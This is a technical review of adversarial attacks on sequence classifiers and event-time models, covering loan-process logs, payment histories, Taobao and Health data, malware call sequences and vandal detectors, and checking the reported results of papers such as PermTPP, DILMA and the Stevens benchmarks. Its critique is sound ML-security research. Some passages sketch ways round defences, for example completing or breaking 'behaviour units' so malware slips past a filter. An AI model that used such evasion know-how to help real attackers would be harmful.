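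Averages of this kind may make sense for two of the four datasets, Electricity and Health. Gupta, Bedathur and De (2022), in *Learning Temporal Point Processes for Efficient Retrieval of Continuous Time Event Sequences*, derive the Electricity marks from changes in the power a household device uses and, in a similar way, the Health marks from ECG recordings of heart patients. PermTPP treats each dataset as having five marks. If the five are ordered levels, a value between two of them is at least a plausible level. The paper shows no such order for the 17 marks in the Taobao shopping data.

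Blending one-hot vectors, as Gumbel-softmax does, would avoid the problem, and the target model by Zuo and colleagues can accept these blends. Perhaps the PermTPP software does this and the equations are a simplification.

It's also unclear whether the target model receives real sequences during testing. The paper describes feeding it perturbed test sequences produced by optimising with the soft matrix, but never mentions converting them to a real order. Mena and colleagues suggest doing this at test time by replacing the soft matrix with the best real permutation. If PermTPP skips this step, the results measure how the model responds to blends of events that no log could contain.

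Converting the matrix at the end could also undo the swap. Suppose P gives Tom's original order a weight of 0.45 and the swapped order a weight of 0.55.

| | Second position | Third position | Shifts needed to restore the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft order | 30.5 | 29.5 | just over 1 minute in total |
| Real swapped order | 35 | 25 | just over 10 minutes in total |

The noise network takes the soft times as input and might move the two events by 0.6 minutes each, which is enough. If the attacker then rounds P to a real permutation and keeps those shifts, Document Verification is at 34.4 and Initial Review at 25.6. Sorting the events by time restores their original order, so only the two 36-second shifts remain of the attack. The attacker could avoid this by running the noise network again after rounding, preferably with a network trained on real orders.

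### Results on four datasets

The sequences average 51 events in Taobao, 41 in Twitter, 300 in Electricity and 500 in Health. The published event totals are much larger than these averages multiplied by the number of sequences. For example, the 10,000 Electricity sequences would contain 3 million events, but the paper lists 60 million. The team may have counted the events before shortening the sequences.

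For comparison, Chakraborty and colleagues adapt two image attacks, PGD (projected gradient descent) and MI-FGSM (a repeated fast gradient sign method with momentum), and two attacks on time-series forecasting, RTS-D and RTS-P. They keep all the attacks' distances within 10% of one another. In the black-box setting, the attacker has a copy of the target that differs only in its random seed. The first table shows the share of marks the target predicts correctly.

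| Data | Marks | No attack | Best other attack, white-box | PermTPP, black-box | PermTPP, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao | 17 | 43.70% | 18.43% | 15.97% | 9.21% |
| Twitter | 3 | 60.45% | 58.90% | 56.56% | 55.84% |
| Electricity | 5 | 92.95% | 92.78% | 91.87% | 87.96% |
| Health | 5 | 63.68% | 62.87% | 61.67% | 42.64% |

On Taobao, the white-box attack lowers the model's accuracy to about 6%, the level of random guessing among 17 marks. On Twitter, it lowers accuracy by less than five percentage points. On Health, accuracy falls by 21 points when the attacker has the target model, but by only 2 when the attacker has a copy trained from a different seed.

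The second table gives the mean absolute error in the predicted times, where a higher figure means a more damaging attack.

| Data | No attack | Best other, black-box | PermTPP, black-box | Best other, white-box | PermTPP, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao | 0.973 | 1.013 | 1.383 | 1.309 | 1.350 |
| Twitter | 0.082 | 0.191 | 0.115 | 0.187 | 0.120 |
| Electricity | 0.005 | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.072 | 0.078 |
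| Health | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.123 | 0.155 | 0.230 |

The paper says PermTPP does better than the other attacks in fourteen of the sixteen comparisons, but its results show thirteen. PermTPP wins all eight on marks and five of the eight on times. RTS-P does better on times for Twitter in both settings and for Electricity in the black-box setting.

Some of the wins are narrow, such as PermTPP's 3% lead over RTS-P in white-box time error on Taobao, and the table doesn't show how much results vary between runs. PermTPP also raises the time error on Taobao slightly more through the copy than with full access, which suggests that a difference this small may mean little. The attack minimises one likelihood for times and marks together, so it might also use the extra access to mislead the model about marks.

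The fall in mark accuracy may overstate the model's mistakes, because the right answers come from the original sequence. Suppose every application goes through the same four steps, in any order as long as the Credit Check comes last, and a perfect model has learned this rule. Given Tom's altered history of Enter Loan Application and Document Verification, it correctly predicts the Initial Review next. The original third event was Document Verification, so this single swap makes one of the model's three predictions count as an error. On Taobao, where shoppers may return to the same category repeatedly, the effect could be smaller, but the paper gives no way to separate it from real errors.

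Average accuracy also doesn't show how the damage is distributed across sequences. On Twitter, the drop from 60.45% to 55.84% could mean that every sequence became slightly harder to predict, or that the model got everything wrong on about one sequence in thirteen. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026), an audit of how timing changes affect a speech model, recommends reporting the share of inputs for which at least one small change is harmful, and how concentrated the harm is. It also recommends reporting both a rate over all tested changes and a rate that weights every input equally, because inputs with many possible changes dominate the first rate.

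### Assigning events to time slots

A newer attack on spiking networks, by Yu and colleagues (2026), avoids the permutation matrix. It divides each recording into ten time slots and moves spikes between them, so the order of the spikes follows from their new slots. To turn its soft probabilities into a real recording for the network, the attack considers all possible moves from most to least probable. It accepts a move if the slot is free and the perturbation budget allows it, and leaves the remaining spikes where they were.

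Yu and colleagues limit the attack in one of three ways: by how far each spike may move, how far all the spikes may move in total, or how many spikes may move. The first limit can allow large changes, because every spike may move, and in a recording with ten time slots, a move of one slot is a tenth of the recording. When the recordings registered only whether a slot contained a spike, an attack that moved each spike by at most one slot succeeded on 92% to 100% of them, depending on the network and dataset.

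They also tested feeding the network the soft version instead of a real recording during the search. The table covers one network on DVS gesture, including "integer" recordings, which keep the number of events in each slot.

| Recordings and limit | Full attack | Soft version during the search | No budget penalty during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no, total movement of 8,000 slots | 98.5% | 84.3% | 76.6% |
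| Yes-or-no, 4,000 spikes moved | 98.9% | 88.6% | 93.0% |
| Integer, total movement of 16,000 slots | 79.1% | 61.5% | 42.4% |
| Integer, three slots per spike | 85.0% | 63.0% | – |

Searching with soft recordings made the attack 10 to 22 percentage points less effective. PermTPP's objective also uses soft sequences throughout, so an attacker who needed real sequences from it might see a similar drop, though spikes and shopping records are very different data. The last column shows that enforcing the budget only when building the real recording isn't enough. Without a penalty that steers the probabilities towards small changes, the search presumably settles on many moves that the budget then rules out.

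An attacker could use the same approach on an event log. The attack would give each of Tom's steps a probability for every time slot in which it could happen, then build a real trace from these probabilities before every run of the model. If Initial Review moved past Document Verification, the next run would use the swapped trace, and the marks would stay whole. The slots would have to be narrow enough to separate neighbouring events, or the attack would need a rule for ordering events that share a slot. One-minute slots between 23:00 and 23:56 would give each event 57 choices, which is a small search for four events but a large one for a case that lasts months.

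## Keeping a changed sequence possible and its label true

An attack can output whole events in a definite order and still prove nothing about the model, because the altered sequence might be impossible or deserve a different label. An altered sequence is semantically valid if it could occur and still means what the attack assumes. An attack can violate semantic validity in several ways, and a safeguard against one often does not prevent the others.

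### Impossible, implausible or relabelled

The table shows three changes that would spoil an attack on Tom's trace.

| Problem | Change to the trace | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Credit Check moves before Enter Loan Application | The bank has no application to check |
| Implausible | Three more Initial Reviews follow the first | Nothing forbids this, but ordinary cases don't look like it |
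| Relabelled | Document Verification and Credit Check disappear | The correct outcome may now be acceptance |

In the last row, the two remaining activities are the same as Sarah's, and the bank accepted her. The trace is possible and ordinary, but a model that now predicts acceptance may be right.

A single edit can cause more than one of these problems. Stevens, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2023), in *Manifold Learning for Adversarial Robustness in Predictive Process Monitoring*, give the example of a healthy person who is 160 cm tall, weighs 50 kg and has a body mass index of 19.5. If an attacker changes only the index to 50, the new value contradicts the height and weight. Anyone who still believed the index would have to change the label to "overweight".

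These problems are easier to see in text. Fursov and colleagues print five questions altered by DILMA, the attack that adjusts a language model to generate replacements, against a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they ask for. They present the five as more ingenious than HotFlip's versions, such as "fear did socrates die". One changes "first frozen foods" to "second frozen foods". The answer is different but is still a food, so the label is still correct. Another changes "country" to "company", so the question now asks for an organisation instead of a place, and its correct label has probably changed. A third asks for the novel between "a bachelor and a play", which is nonsense. Only the "company" question clearly puts the label in doubt, but one in five is a high rate for examples chosen to show the attack at its best.

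### How ordinary the added payments are

Fursov and colleagues note that neighbouring payments in a customer's history may have no logical connection, so almost any extra payment is possible. The main question is how unusual the extra payment looks, which they measured on Age 1, the dataset with 187 merchant codes.

| How the attacker chose the payments | Share of all codes used | Share already in the client's history | Perplexity |
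|---|---|---|---|
| At random, every code equally likely | 0.99 | 0.47 | 7.49 |
| At random, common codes more likely | 0.37 | 0.99 | 3.02 |
| Replaced by sampling | 0.62 | 0.80 | 4.28 |
| Appended by sampling | 0.77 | 0.58 | 6.01 |
| Replaced by gradient | 0.15 | 0.57 | 4.71 |
| Appended by gradient | 0.08 | 0.11 | 17.76 |

Appended payments chosen using the gradient look stranger than payments picked blindly. The gradient attack relies on about 15 codes, and only one in nine of its payments is of a kind the client has made before. These stranger payments gain the attacker little when the gradient comes from a substitute model, because four of them change about as many predictions on Age 1 as two sampled payments.

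If the last column covers only the chosen payments, it probably contains logarithms of perplexity. When all 187 codes are equally likely, the average perplexity can't be below 187, whichever language model measures it. The reported 7.49 is too low to be a perplexity, but it is well above 5.2, the natural logarithm of 187. If the values are logarithms, the language model assigns a typical payment appended by gradient a probability of about one in 50 million, compared with one in 20 for a payment drawn by frequency. If the column covers whole histories instead, the comparison is uneven because the attacks change different numbers of payments.

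LM FGSM, a version of the gradient attack that replaces payments, uses the language model as a filter by taking the nearest code whose perplexity is below a set threshold. The table shows the share of predictions changed with and without this filter.

| Data | GRU through a GRU, no filter | With filter | LSTM through a CNN, no filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | 51% | 50% | 52% | 55% |
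| Age 2 | 79% | 80% | 22% | 62% |
| Client leaving | 53% | 56% | 70% | 45% |
| Scoring | 33% | 33% | 24% | not reported |

When both models were GRUs, the filter did not reduce the attack's success. Either plausible replacements are easy to find or the threshold was too loose to exclude much. Fursov and colleagues give no plausibility figures for the filtered attack, so we can't tell which. When the models had different architectures, the filter nearly tripled the attack's success on Age 2 but cut it by more than a third on Client leaving. I would expect ordinary-looking payments to transfer better between models, but only the Age 2 result fits that expectation.

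### Allowed positions and insertion only

The simplest safeguard for a business process is a list of the positions where each event is allowed. Stevens and colleagues use such a list in their 2024 benchmark when they replace a chosen number of events. It stops an attacker from starting Tom's trace with a Credit Check if no case ever started with one.

The list ignores how events combine. Suppose half of the bank's cases review the application before verifying the documents, and the other half do it in the reverse order. The list then allows both Initial Review and Document Verification in second and third place, so it accepts a trace with two verifications and no review, although no case has skipped the review. The list also becomes more permissive in long processes, because one repeated step near the start shifts every later event by one place.

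An attacker who can only insert events can't remove a required step, but can still add a forbidden one. In *Generating Feasible and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Outcome Prediction of Business Processes*, Stevens, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) give the rule that a client cannot apply twice for the same loan. Inserting a second Enter Loan Application event would break this rule. Similarly, inserting a system call that ends a program would stop the rest of its calls from running. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) consider keeping malware working perhaps the greatest challenge for attackers in this area.

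### Rules about order

Temporal logic can express rules that a list of positions can't. Suppose the bank never runs a Credit Check before a Document Verification. In symbols, the rule is

(¬Credit Check U Document Verification) ∨ □¬Credit Check

where ¬ means "not", U means "until", ∨ means "or" and □ means "always". Either no Credit Check happens until a Document Verification has happened, or no Credit Check happens at all. The second half matters for prefixes. Tom's first two events contain neither activity, and they shouldn't count as a violation just because the verification is still to come.

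*Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2025) builds such rules into a search for counterfactual explanations, which are changed inputs that would have led the model to a different prediction, such as a version of Tom's trace that the model accepts. In the paper's running example, an estate agency always runs an automatic check before any manual one and contacts each customer through a single channel. Of five candidate traces, one breaks the first rule because the manual check comes first, and two break the second because the agency contacts the customer by phone and then by text message or email.

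The method converts each rule into an automaton, a machine that reads the trace one event at a time and changes state. For the bank's rule, the states are "waiting", "verified" and "broken". A replacement is safe if it leads to the same next state as the original event.

| Tom's event | State before | State after | Safe replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter Loan Application | Waiting | Waiting | Initial Review |
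| Initial Review | Waiting | Waiting | Enter Loan Application |
| Document Verification | Waiting | Verified | None |
| Credit Check | Verified | Verified | Any activity |

Every safe replacement leaves the later states unchanged, so a trace that followed the rule still follows it after the change. The method also rejects some changes that would obey the rule. For example, it doesn't allow Tom's Initial Review to be replaced with a Document Verification, because the automaton would then reach "verified" one event early. A simpler version never removes or introduces any activity that the rule mentions, so only the first two events in Tom's trace can change.

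Buliga and colleagues compared these versions with a standard genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates candidate traces and keeps those with the best scores. The score included a term for obeying the rules. They also tested a version that repeats each mutation until the trace obeys the rules. The table covers the loan log BPIC2012, with rules that mention half of the activities.

| Method | Activities changed | Running time |
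|---|---|---|
| Rules only in the score | 7.8 | 535 seconds |
| Mutate and retry | 5.6 | 1,500 seconds |
| Automaton | 4.1 | 780 seconds |
| Leave the rules' activities alone | 3.5 | 451 seconds |

Enforcing the rules didn't require bigger changes to the traces. When the rules were only part of the score, 80% to 99% of the traces obeyed them on average, so up to a fifth described cases that couldn't happen. These figures may understate how well the standard algorithm can follow the rules, because the score as printed penalizes obeying a rule, just as it penalizes distance from the original trace. This is probably a misprint, but software that followed it would have pushed the search towards violations.

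A trace that obeys the rules can still be unusual. Buliga and colleagues measured the distance from each new trace to the most similar real one. When the rules mentioned a quarter of the activities, this distance on BPIC2012 was about 9.7 for the three methods that enforced the rules and 6.4 for the one that didn't.

### Where the rules come from

The rules must be known before an attack can follow them. *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge*, a 2024 paper on the same approach, assumes that the rules are given. Stevens, Ouyang and colleagues instead learn them from the log, keeping only patterns that hold in every case.

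Learning rules from a log can produce rules that nobody intended. One of the building-permit logs in the 2024 benchmark has 380 activities and only 696 traces, nearly all of them different. If an activity occurs in only one case, whatever came before it in that case has "always" come before it, so a learned rule might forbid something that is merely rare. One badly recorded case is also enough to hide a real rule.

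Stevens, Ouyang and colleagues also learn patterns that hold in every case with the desired outcome, and require the counterfactual to follow them. This suits an explanation, which should show Tom what an accepted application looks like. An attack on Tom's trace has to keep the patterns of rejected cases instead, because it succeeds only if the bank would still have rejected him.

### When a rule decides the label

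For some event logs, a rule determines the correct label after a change. Five of the eleven logs in the 2024 benchmark record building permits in Dutch municipalities, and each case's label depends on whether it follows the rule that whenever the municipality sends a confirmation receipt, it must later retrieve missing data.

A case in which the municipality never sends a receipt follows the rule automatically. If an attacker replaces one of its events with "send confirmation receipt" and no retrieval comes later, the case breaks the rule, so its correct label changes.

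This is why Stevens, De Smedt and colleagues, in *Assessing the Robustness in Predictive Process Monitoring through Adversarial Attacks* (2022), changed only event attributes other than the activity. They argued that reordering activities would very likely change the outcome. The 2023 study also replaced activities, relying on autoencoders to preserve the label, and the 2024 benchmark continued this approach.

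With a rule like the one for building permits, the attacker can put the altered prefix back into the full case and compute the new label instead of assuming it. They can then exclude any attack that changes the label from the count. Stevens and colleagues report no such check in the benchmark, although one of their attacks replaces every activity in the prefix.

### Changing a trace through its code

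The 2023 and 2024 studies use a variational autoencoder to compress each trace into a short list of numbers, its code. The encoder gives a mean μ and a spread s for each number in the code. The code itself is a random draw,

z = μ + s · ε

where ε comes from a standard normal distribution. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises codes that stray from a standard normal distribution. For each number in the code, the usual penalty is

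½ (μ² + s² − log s² − 1)

which is zero when μ is 0 and s is 1. An encoder that gave every trace these values would avoid the penalty completely, but its codes would contain no information about the trace.

Stevens and colleagues train one autoencoder on each outcome. To attack Tom's trace, they use the one trained on rejected applications, in one of three ways:

- **Projection** edits the trace first, then encodes and decodes the result.
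- **Latent sampling** encodes the original trace and draws new codes around its mean.
- **Gradient steps** move the code in the direction that changes the classifier's prediction, while keeping it close to the original.

The decoder produces events until it reaches an end marker, so the length can change, and the attack keeps the closest of several candidates.

A decoder trained only on rejected applications can return a trace that is common among them but even more common among accepted ones. This weakens the argument for label invariance, which is that such a decoder returns traces that look rejected. Suppose the two outcomes are equally frequent, and a trace makes up 2% of rejected cases and 5% of accepted ones. The decoder could reasonably produce that trace, yet 71% of the cases with it were accepted.

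The 2023 study correctly states that the original label must remain the most probable one given the altered trace. Training on one class doesn't guarantee this, so an attacker would have to compare how likely the trace is under both classes, weighted by how common each class is.

### Eight attacks on eleven event logs

The 2024 benchmark covers three prediction tasks on loan applications, five on building permits and three on hospital patients with sepsis. The attacked models are logistic regression, an LSTM and two models built from decision trees (random forest and XGBoost). Their average AUC before the attacks ranges from 0.80 to 0.85. The table gives each attack's average success rate, followed by details for the loan tasks.

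| Attack | Success, all logs | Success, loans | Length after attack | Edits | Distance between codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last event | 12.17% | 14% | 31 | 1.0 | 0.0013 |
| Three events | 13.83% | 12% | 31 | 3.0 | 0.0071 |
| Gradient steps | 33.17% | 53% | 35 | 16.0 | 0.0066 |
| All events | 38.05% | 41% | 31 | 29.4 | 0.0201 |
| Last event, projected | 45% | 66% | 39 | 31.1 | 0.0214 |
| All events, projected | 49.04% | 66% | 39 | 31.1 | 0.0185 |
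| Three events, projected | 50.08% | 66% | 39 | 31.1 | 0.0186 |
| Latent sampling | 50.17% | 66% | 39 | 31.1 | 0.0185 |

Stevens and colleagues conclude that latent sampling is the most effective attack and that the LSTM is the most vulnerable model. They describe the projected and sampled attacks as the most desirable because these succeed with more or less small changes. But the changes are large on the loan tasks, where an attack that makes 31 edits to reach a trace of 39 events has rewritten most of the case.

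The ranking is also odd. Projecting the attack on the last event raises its success rate from 12% to 45%, although projection is meant to restrict an attack to realistic traces, which should make it harder. Latent sampling does better than gradient steps, even though it draws codes at random and the gradient attack has full access to the model. The gradient attack also ran only against the LSTM, the easiest target.

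### The attack or the decoder?

These results would make sense if the autoencoder reconstructed traces poorly. The model would then change its prediction because the reconstruction had altered the trace, whatever the attacker had done beforehand.

The four attacks at the bottom of the table support this explanation. Editing one event, three events or all of them before projection gives the same success rate and number of edits as editing none and sampling a code, so the attacker's choices seem to make no difference. Decoding also lengthens the traces from an average of 31 events to 39, close to the 40 in the longest prefix in the data. On the building permits, decoding shortens the traces from 26 events to 12, so at least 14 of the roughly 24 edits there must be deletions.

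Stevens and colleagues warn that the decoder is sensitive, which could also explain many edits. But a sensitive decoder should respond differently to different codes, and the four attacks have almost identical averages.

The distances between codes suggest that the decoder gets little information about which trace to rebuild. Training pushes the codes towards a distribution in which each number typically varies by about 1, but replacing every event in a loan trace moves its code by only 0.02. If completely different traces have nearly the same code, the decoder may return much the same trace each time. This common failure of variational autoencoders is called posterior collapse.

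The success rates allow another rough test. If a model predicted the same class for every decoded trace, attacks would always succeed on traces from the other class and always fail on the rest. The success rate would then equal the other class's share of the attacked traces.

| Tasks | Average share of positive cases | Average share of negative cases | Success of latent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
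| Loans | 33% | 67% | 66% |
| Building permits | 40% | 60% | 38% |
| Sepsis | 31% | 69% | 48% |

The loan and building-permit results are within two percentage points of a class's share. The sepsis result isn't close to either class's share, though it could match if the constant prediction differed between the three tasks. The loan and building-permit matches could be a coincidence, because the attacks start only from correctly classified prefixes, whose mix of classes may differ from that of the whole log. Still, a bad decoder would explain both the matches and the identical scores.

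The gradient attack is harder to explain this way. It also returns decoded traces, but it averages only 6.5 edits on the building permits, which would be impossible if decoding always introduced about 24. The average may combine traces that barely changed with traces that changed a lot. If every trace had changed by the same amount, the reported L1 distance of 9.85 would imply an L2 distance of 3.14, but the reported L2 distance is 1.90. The gradient attack might also use its autoencoder differently, since Stevens and colleagues adapted the attack from a separate method for counterfactual explanations.

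An experimenter could settle most of this by encoding each trace, decoding it without editing it or adding noise, and counting the resulting edits and changed predictions. Stevens and colleagues report neither number. If reconstruction alone made 31 edits and changed 66% of the loan predictions, latent sampling would have contributed nothing, whereas two edits and 5% would mean that most of the damage came from the attack.

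They also don't test whether the decoded traces are possible. They argue that the traces follow the rules of the process because the autoencoder learned from real cases. The counterfactual method of Stevens, Ouyang and colleagues also uses an autoencoder but adds explicit rules to it. Applying those rules to the decoded traces would show how many are possible.

Another useful comparison, which needs no autoencoder, is to replace Tom's trace with a real trace from another rejected applicant, chosen at random. The new trace is certainly possible and its label is certainly right, and this "attack" succeeds whenever the model misclassifies the other applicant. An attack that rewrites most of a trace should beat that success rate before it counts as evidence that the model is fragile.

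## Retraining and detection as tests of an attack

A bank that knows about an attack can retrain its model on attacked sequences with their correct labels, which is called adversarial training, or train a second model to detect attacked sequences. Researchers also use these defences to test the attack. If retraining stops the attack, the weakness it exploited was easy to correct, and if a detector finds the attacked sequences, they share a recognisable pattern.

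### A minimum inside a maximum

Without its penalty terms, the training objective of Chakraborty and colleagues for models of timed events is

max over w of min over H′ of Σ L(H | w, H′)

where w stands for the model's parameters and L is the log-likelihood of the real events given the altered history H′. The inner minimum is the attack, which looks for the history that makes the real events seem least likely. The outer maximum adjusts the model to raise that worst value. Suppose one model gives Tom's Credit Check a probability of 0.9 on his real trace and 0.1 after the most damaging change allowed, while another gives it 0.8 and 0.5. Ordinary training favours the first model and adversarial training the second.

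The printed objective also includes the attack's distance penalty, which rises as the model gives the correct mark a lower probability, so the outer maximization partly rewards uncertainty. With a combined weight of 2, training would discourage the model from giving the correct mark a probability above 0.5. Leaving the penalty out of the model update would fix this.

Nobody can compute the inner minimum exactly for long sequences, so training relies on whatever an attack finds. In both their DILMA paper and their payments study, Fursov and colleagues use a simpler version in which they generate attacked examples, add them to the training data with the original labels and train again.

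### Which attacks survive retraining

Fursov and colleagues retrained DILMA's target models on 5,000 attacked examples. The table shows each attack's normalised accuracy drop before and after.

| Data | 5,000 as a share of the original training set | HotFlip | SamplingFool | Sampled DILMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 4% | 0.78 → 0.39 | 0.49 → 0.47 | 0.59 → 0.54 |
| Question types | 92% | 0.75 → 0.27 | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.60 → 0.56 |
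| Film reviews (SST-2) | 6% | 0.84 → 0.14 | 0.44 → 0.41 | 0.52 → 0.51 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 52% | 0.62 → 0.21 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.47 → 0.40 |
| Insurance fraud | 2% | 0.21 → 0.03 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.06 → 0.06 |
| Payments, age group | 0.2% | 0.83 → 0.68 | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.76 → 0.75 |
| Payments, gender | 2% | 0.97 → 0.10 | 0.72 → 0.71 | 0.83 → 0.82 |

HotFlip lost at least half its score on every dataset except age, while the two sampling attacks lost almost nothing. A shortage of examples doesn't explain the sampling attacks' resistance, because sampled DILMA also remained effective on the question data, where the 5,000 examples nearly doubled the training set.

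On SST-2, retraining cut the average drop in the probability of the correct class from 0.63 to 0.43 for sampled DILMA, but barely changed the attack's normalised accuracy drop. Retraining had made the model harder to mislead, but not by enough to change many predictions.

For HotFlip on the age data, retraining changed the average drop from 0.20 to −0.17, so the attack now made the model more confident in the right answer. The model had probably learned to use the replacements HotFlip makes most often as clues to the label. HotFlip still had a normalised accuracy drop of 0.68, but this metric counts every change of prediction, so the score may include many predictions that the attack corrected.

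It's also unclear how thoroughly the attacks searched for weaknesses after retraining. Fursov and colleagues give one average edit count per attack because it was the same before and after retraining. We would expect this if the attacks still relied on the old substitute instead of searching the retrained model for new weaknesses. HotFlip might recover some of its strength with new gradients.

An attack can survive retraining without having found a lasting weakness. The retraining data keeps the original label even where DILMA has changed the right answer, as in its "company" question, so a good model would still be counted as wrong on such examples. On the age data the labels stay correct, but the attacks may survive only because so many of the model's predictions are borderline.

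In the payments study, Fursov and colleagues found that training on about 15,000 attacked examples made a model robust to most of their attacks on Age 2. SamplingFool still worked, though less well. The target model's original training set contained only about 4,500 clients, so this defence required more than three attacked histories for every real one.

### A second model as a detector

A detector is a classifier trained on original sequences labelled 0 and attacked ones labelled 1. Fursov and colleagues trained one for each of DILMA's datasets and attacks, using 10,000 samples. The table gives the ROC AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and a low value means the attack is hard to detect.

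| Data | HotFlip | SamplingFool | Sampled DILMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Question types | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Insurance fraud | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Payments, age group | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Payments, gender | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

According to the paper's summary, detectors do only slightly better than guessing against SamplingFool and DILMA. That is wrong for DILMA on the insurance data, where the detector scores 0.97. It's also a poor description of the gender data, where a detector ranks a history attacked by DILMA above an original one 83% of the time, although DILMA looks excellent there if we consider only retraining.

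The payments study reports detection accuracy on an equal mix of original and attacked histories, so guessing would give 50%.

| Attack | Age 1 | Age 2 | Client leaving | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments replaced by sampling (SamplingFool) | 50% | 62% | 66% | 42% |
| Payments replaced by gradient | 49% | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| Payments appended by sampling | 99.8% | 98.6% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
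| Payments appended by gradient | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 100% |

Detecting appended payments is good news for banks, because appending is the only operation that clients can usually perform. It is strange, though, that on Age 1 the detector missed SamplingFool's replacement of about 13 payments per client but caught nearly every history with two appended payments from a similar language model. Perhaps the detector learned to recognise unusual lengths or endings. Testing it on histories extended with each client's own next payments would show whether it also flags harmless additions.

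Even a very accurate detector may raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one client in 1,000 attacks the model, and the detector is right 99% of the time for both honest clients and attackers. Among 100,000 clients, it would catch 99 of the 100 attackers but also flag 999 honest clients, so only 9% of its alarms would be correct. Fursov and colleagues suggest discarding suspicious sequences, but in this example 91% of the discarded sequences would come from honest clients.

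### Training on someone else's attack

Chakraborty and colleagues trained models of timed events on examples from three other attacks (PGD, MI-FGSM and RTS-D), then attacked the models with PermTPP, which reorders events and shifts their times. The table shows the percentage of marks predicted correctly. "Copy" means the attacker used a separately trained model instead of the target.

| Training data | Taobao, no attack | Taobao, copy | Taobao, full access | Health, no attack | Health, copy | Health, full access |
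|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.70 | 15.97 | 9.21 | 63.68 | 61.67 | 42.64 |
| PGD | 46.31 | 41.52 | 18.56 | 64.37 | 49.83 | 40.80 |
| MI-FGSM | 46.53 | 41.42 | 19.94 | 64.36 | 61.65 | 53.67 |
| RTS-D | 47.09 | 41.58 | 21.12 | 64.34 | 60.29 | 49.14 |

On Taobao, this training removed most of the damage from an attack built using a copy of the model, but an attacker with full access to the model itself still cut accuracy to about 19% to 21%, less than half its normal level. Testing a defence only against attacks built using the copy would therefore make it look far stronger than it is.

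Training on one attack can also make another more harmful. On Health, the PGD-trained model did worse against PermTPP than the ordinary model in both settings. When the attack was made through the copy, the PGD-trained model's accuracy was 49.83%, compared with 61.67% for the ordinary model. None of the training methods lowered accuracy on clean data, and all three raised it on Taobao, perhaps because the dataset is small and the extra examples helped.

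Chakraborty and colleagues also trained a model on PermTPP's own examples, and report the results for Taobao. Under a PermTPP attack, this model predicted marks better than models trained on the other attacks. It predicted times about as well as a model trained on RTS-P, and better when the attacker used a copy. But it had the advantage of being tested on the same kind of attack it was trained on.

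### Removing the suspicious events

A defender can also remove suspicious events and classify what remains. The winners of the credit-default competition did this with a filter that checks each payment separately. Zaytsev and colleagues report that an attack built on a single boosting model lowered the ROC AUC of a mixture of five boosting models from 0.75 to 0.53. With the filter, the attack lowered it only to 0.72. The AUC on clean data hardly changed. If the filter wrongly flags an honest client's payment, the client loses that payment from their history instead of having the whole application rejected.

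*An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* keeps only fragments that help to identify malicious software:

1. It takes fragments from unaltered program logs and scores how well each one predicts whether a program is malicious or harmless. The best become "behaviour units".
2. In a new sequence, it looks for units whose events all appear in the right order, even with other events between them, and deletes everything else.
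3. One Transformer summarises each unit, and others read the units together with their events.

In the paper's example, the units are D–C–H, B–G–A and D–F, and the sequence is D, E, B, G, E, C, H, A. The first two units are complete, so the method keeps D, B, G, C, H, A and drops both Es.

The test attack inserted machine-generated harmless fragments into the call sequences of malicious Android apps. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious sequences caught.

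| Defence | Few insertions (5%) | Many insertions (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (LSTM) | 0.961 | 0.753 |
| Adversarial training | 0.964 | 0.850 |
| LSTM reading only the behaviour units | 0.961 | 0.870 |
| Counts of critical events (GuardOL) | 0.933 | 0.911 |
| Full method | 0.971 | 0.923 |

Without insertions, the full method scored 0.983 and the plain LSTM 0.987. GuardOL ignores the order of events but still scores within 0.012 of the full method at 40%, so most of the protection seems to come from choosing the right events.

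The attack used random positions and did not account for the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could add one F after the D in the example. This completes the unit D–F, so the F passes the filter. They could also replace C with a different call that does the same job. The unit D–C–H would then be incomplete, and the method would drop D and H as well.

### Training on simulated attackers

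*ROBAD* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2025) trains a detector of vandals and fake reviewers on simulated attacks. One Transformer component summarises each post and another summarises the user's sequence of posts. The model is trained on two versions of each user's sequence, one as recorded and one with an artificial next post added at the end, to classify both correctly.

A second loss pulls the two versions of each user together and pushes different users apart:

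−log [ exp(sim(z, z′)) / Σ exp(sim(z, zᵢ)) ]

Here z and z′ are the summaries of the original and attacked versions, the zᵢ are other users' summaries, and sim is the cosine similarity. This loss also pushes two vandals apart, which may be why it helped only at a low weight. The best weight was 0.1, and at 0.9 the F1 score on Wikipedia fell from 0.701 to 0.584.

The table shows F1 scores before an attack and after one new post, generated by either the trained attack PETGEN or the language model LLaMA.

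| Model | Wikipedia: none | PETGEN | LLaMA | Yelp: none | PETGEN | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.666 | 0.591 | 0.581 | 0.683 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| ROBAD without simulated attacks | 0.690 | 0.652 | 0.619 | 0.678 | 0.647 | 0.631 |
| ROBAD | 0.701 | 0.695 | 0.697 | 0.708 | 0.700 | 0.682 |

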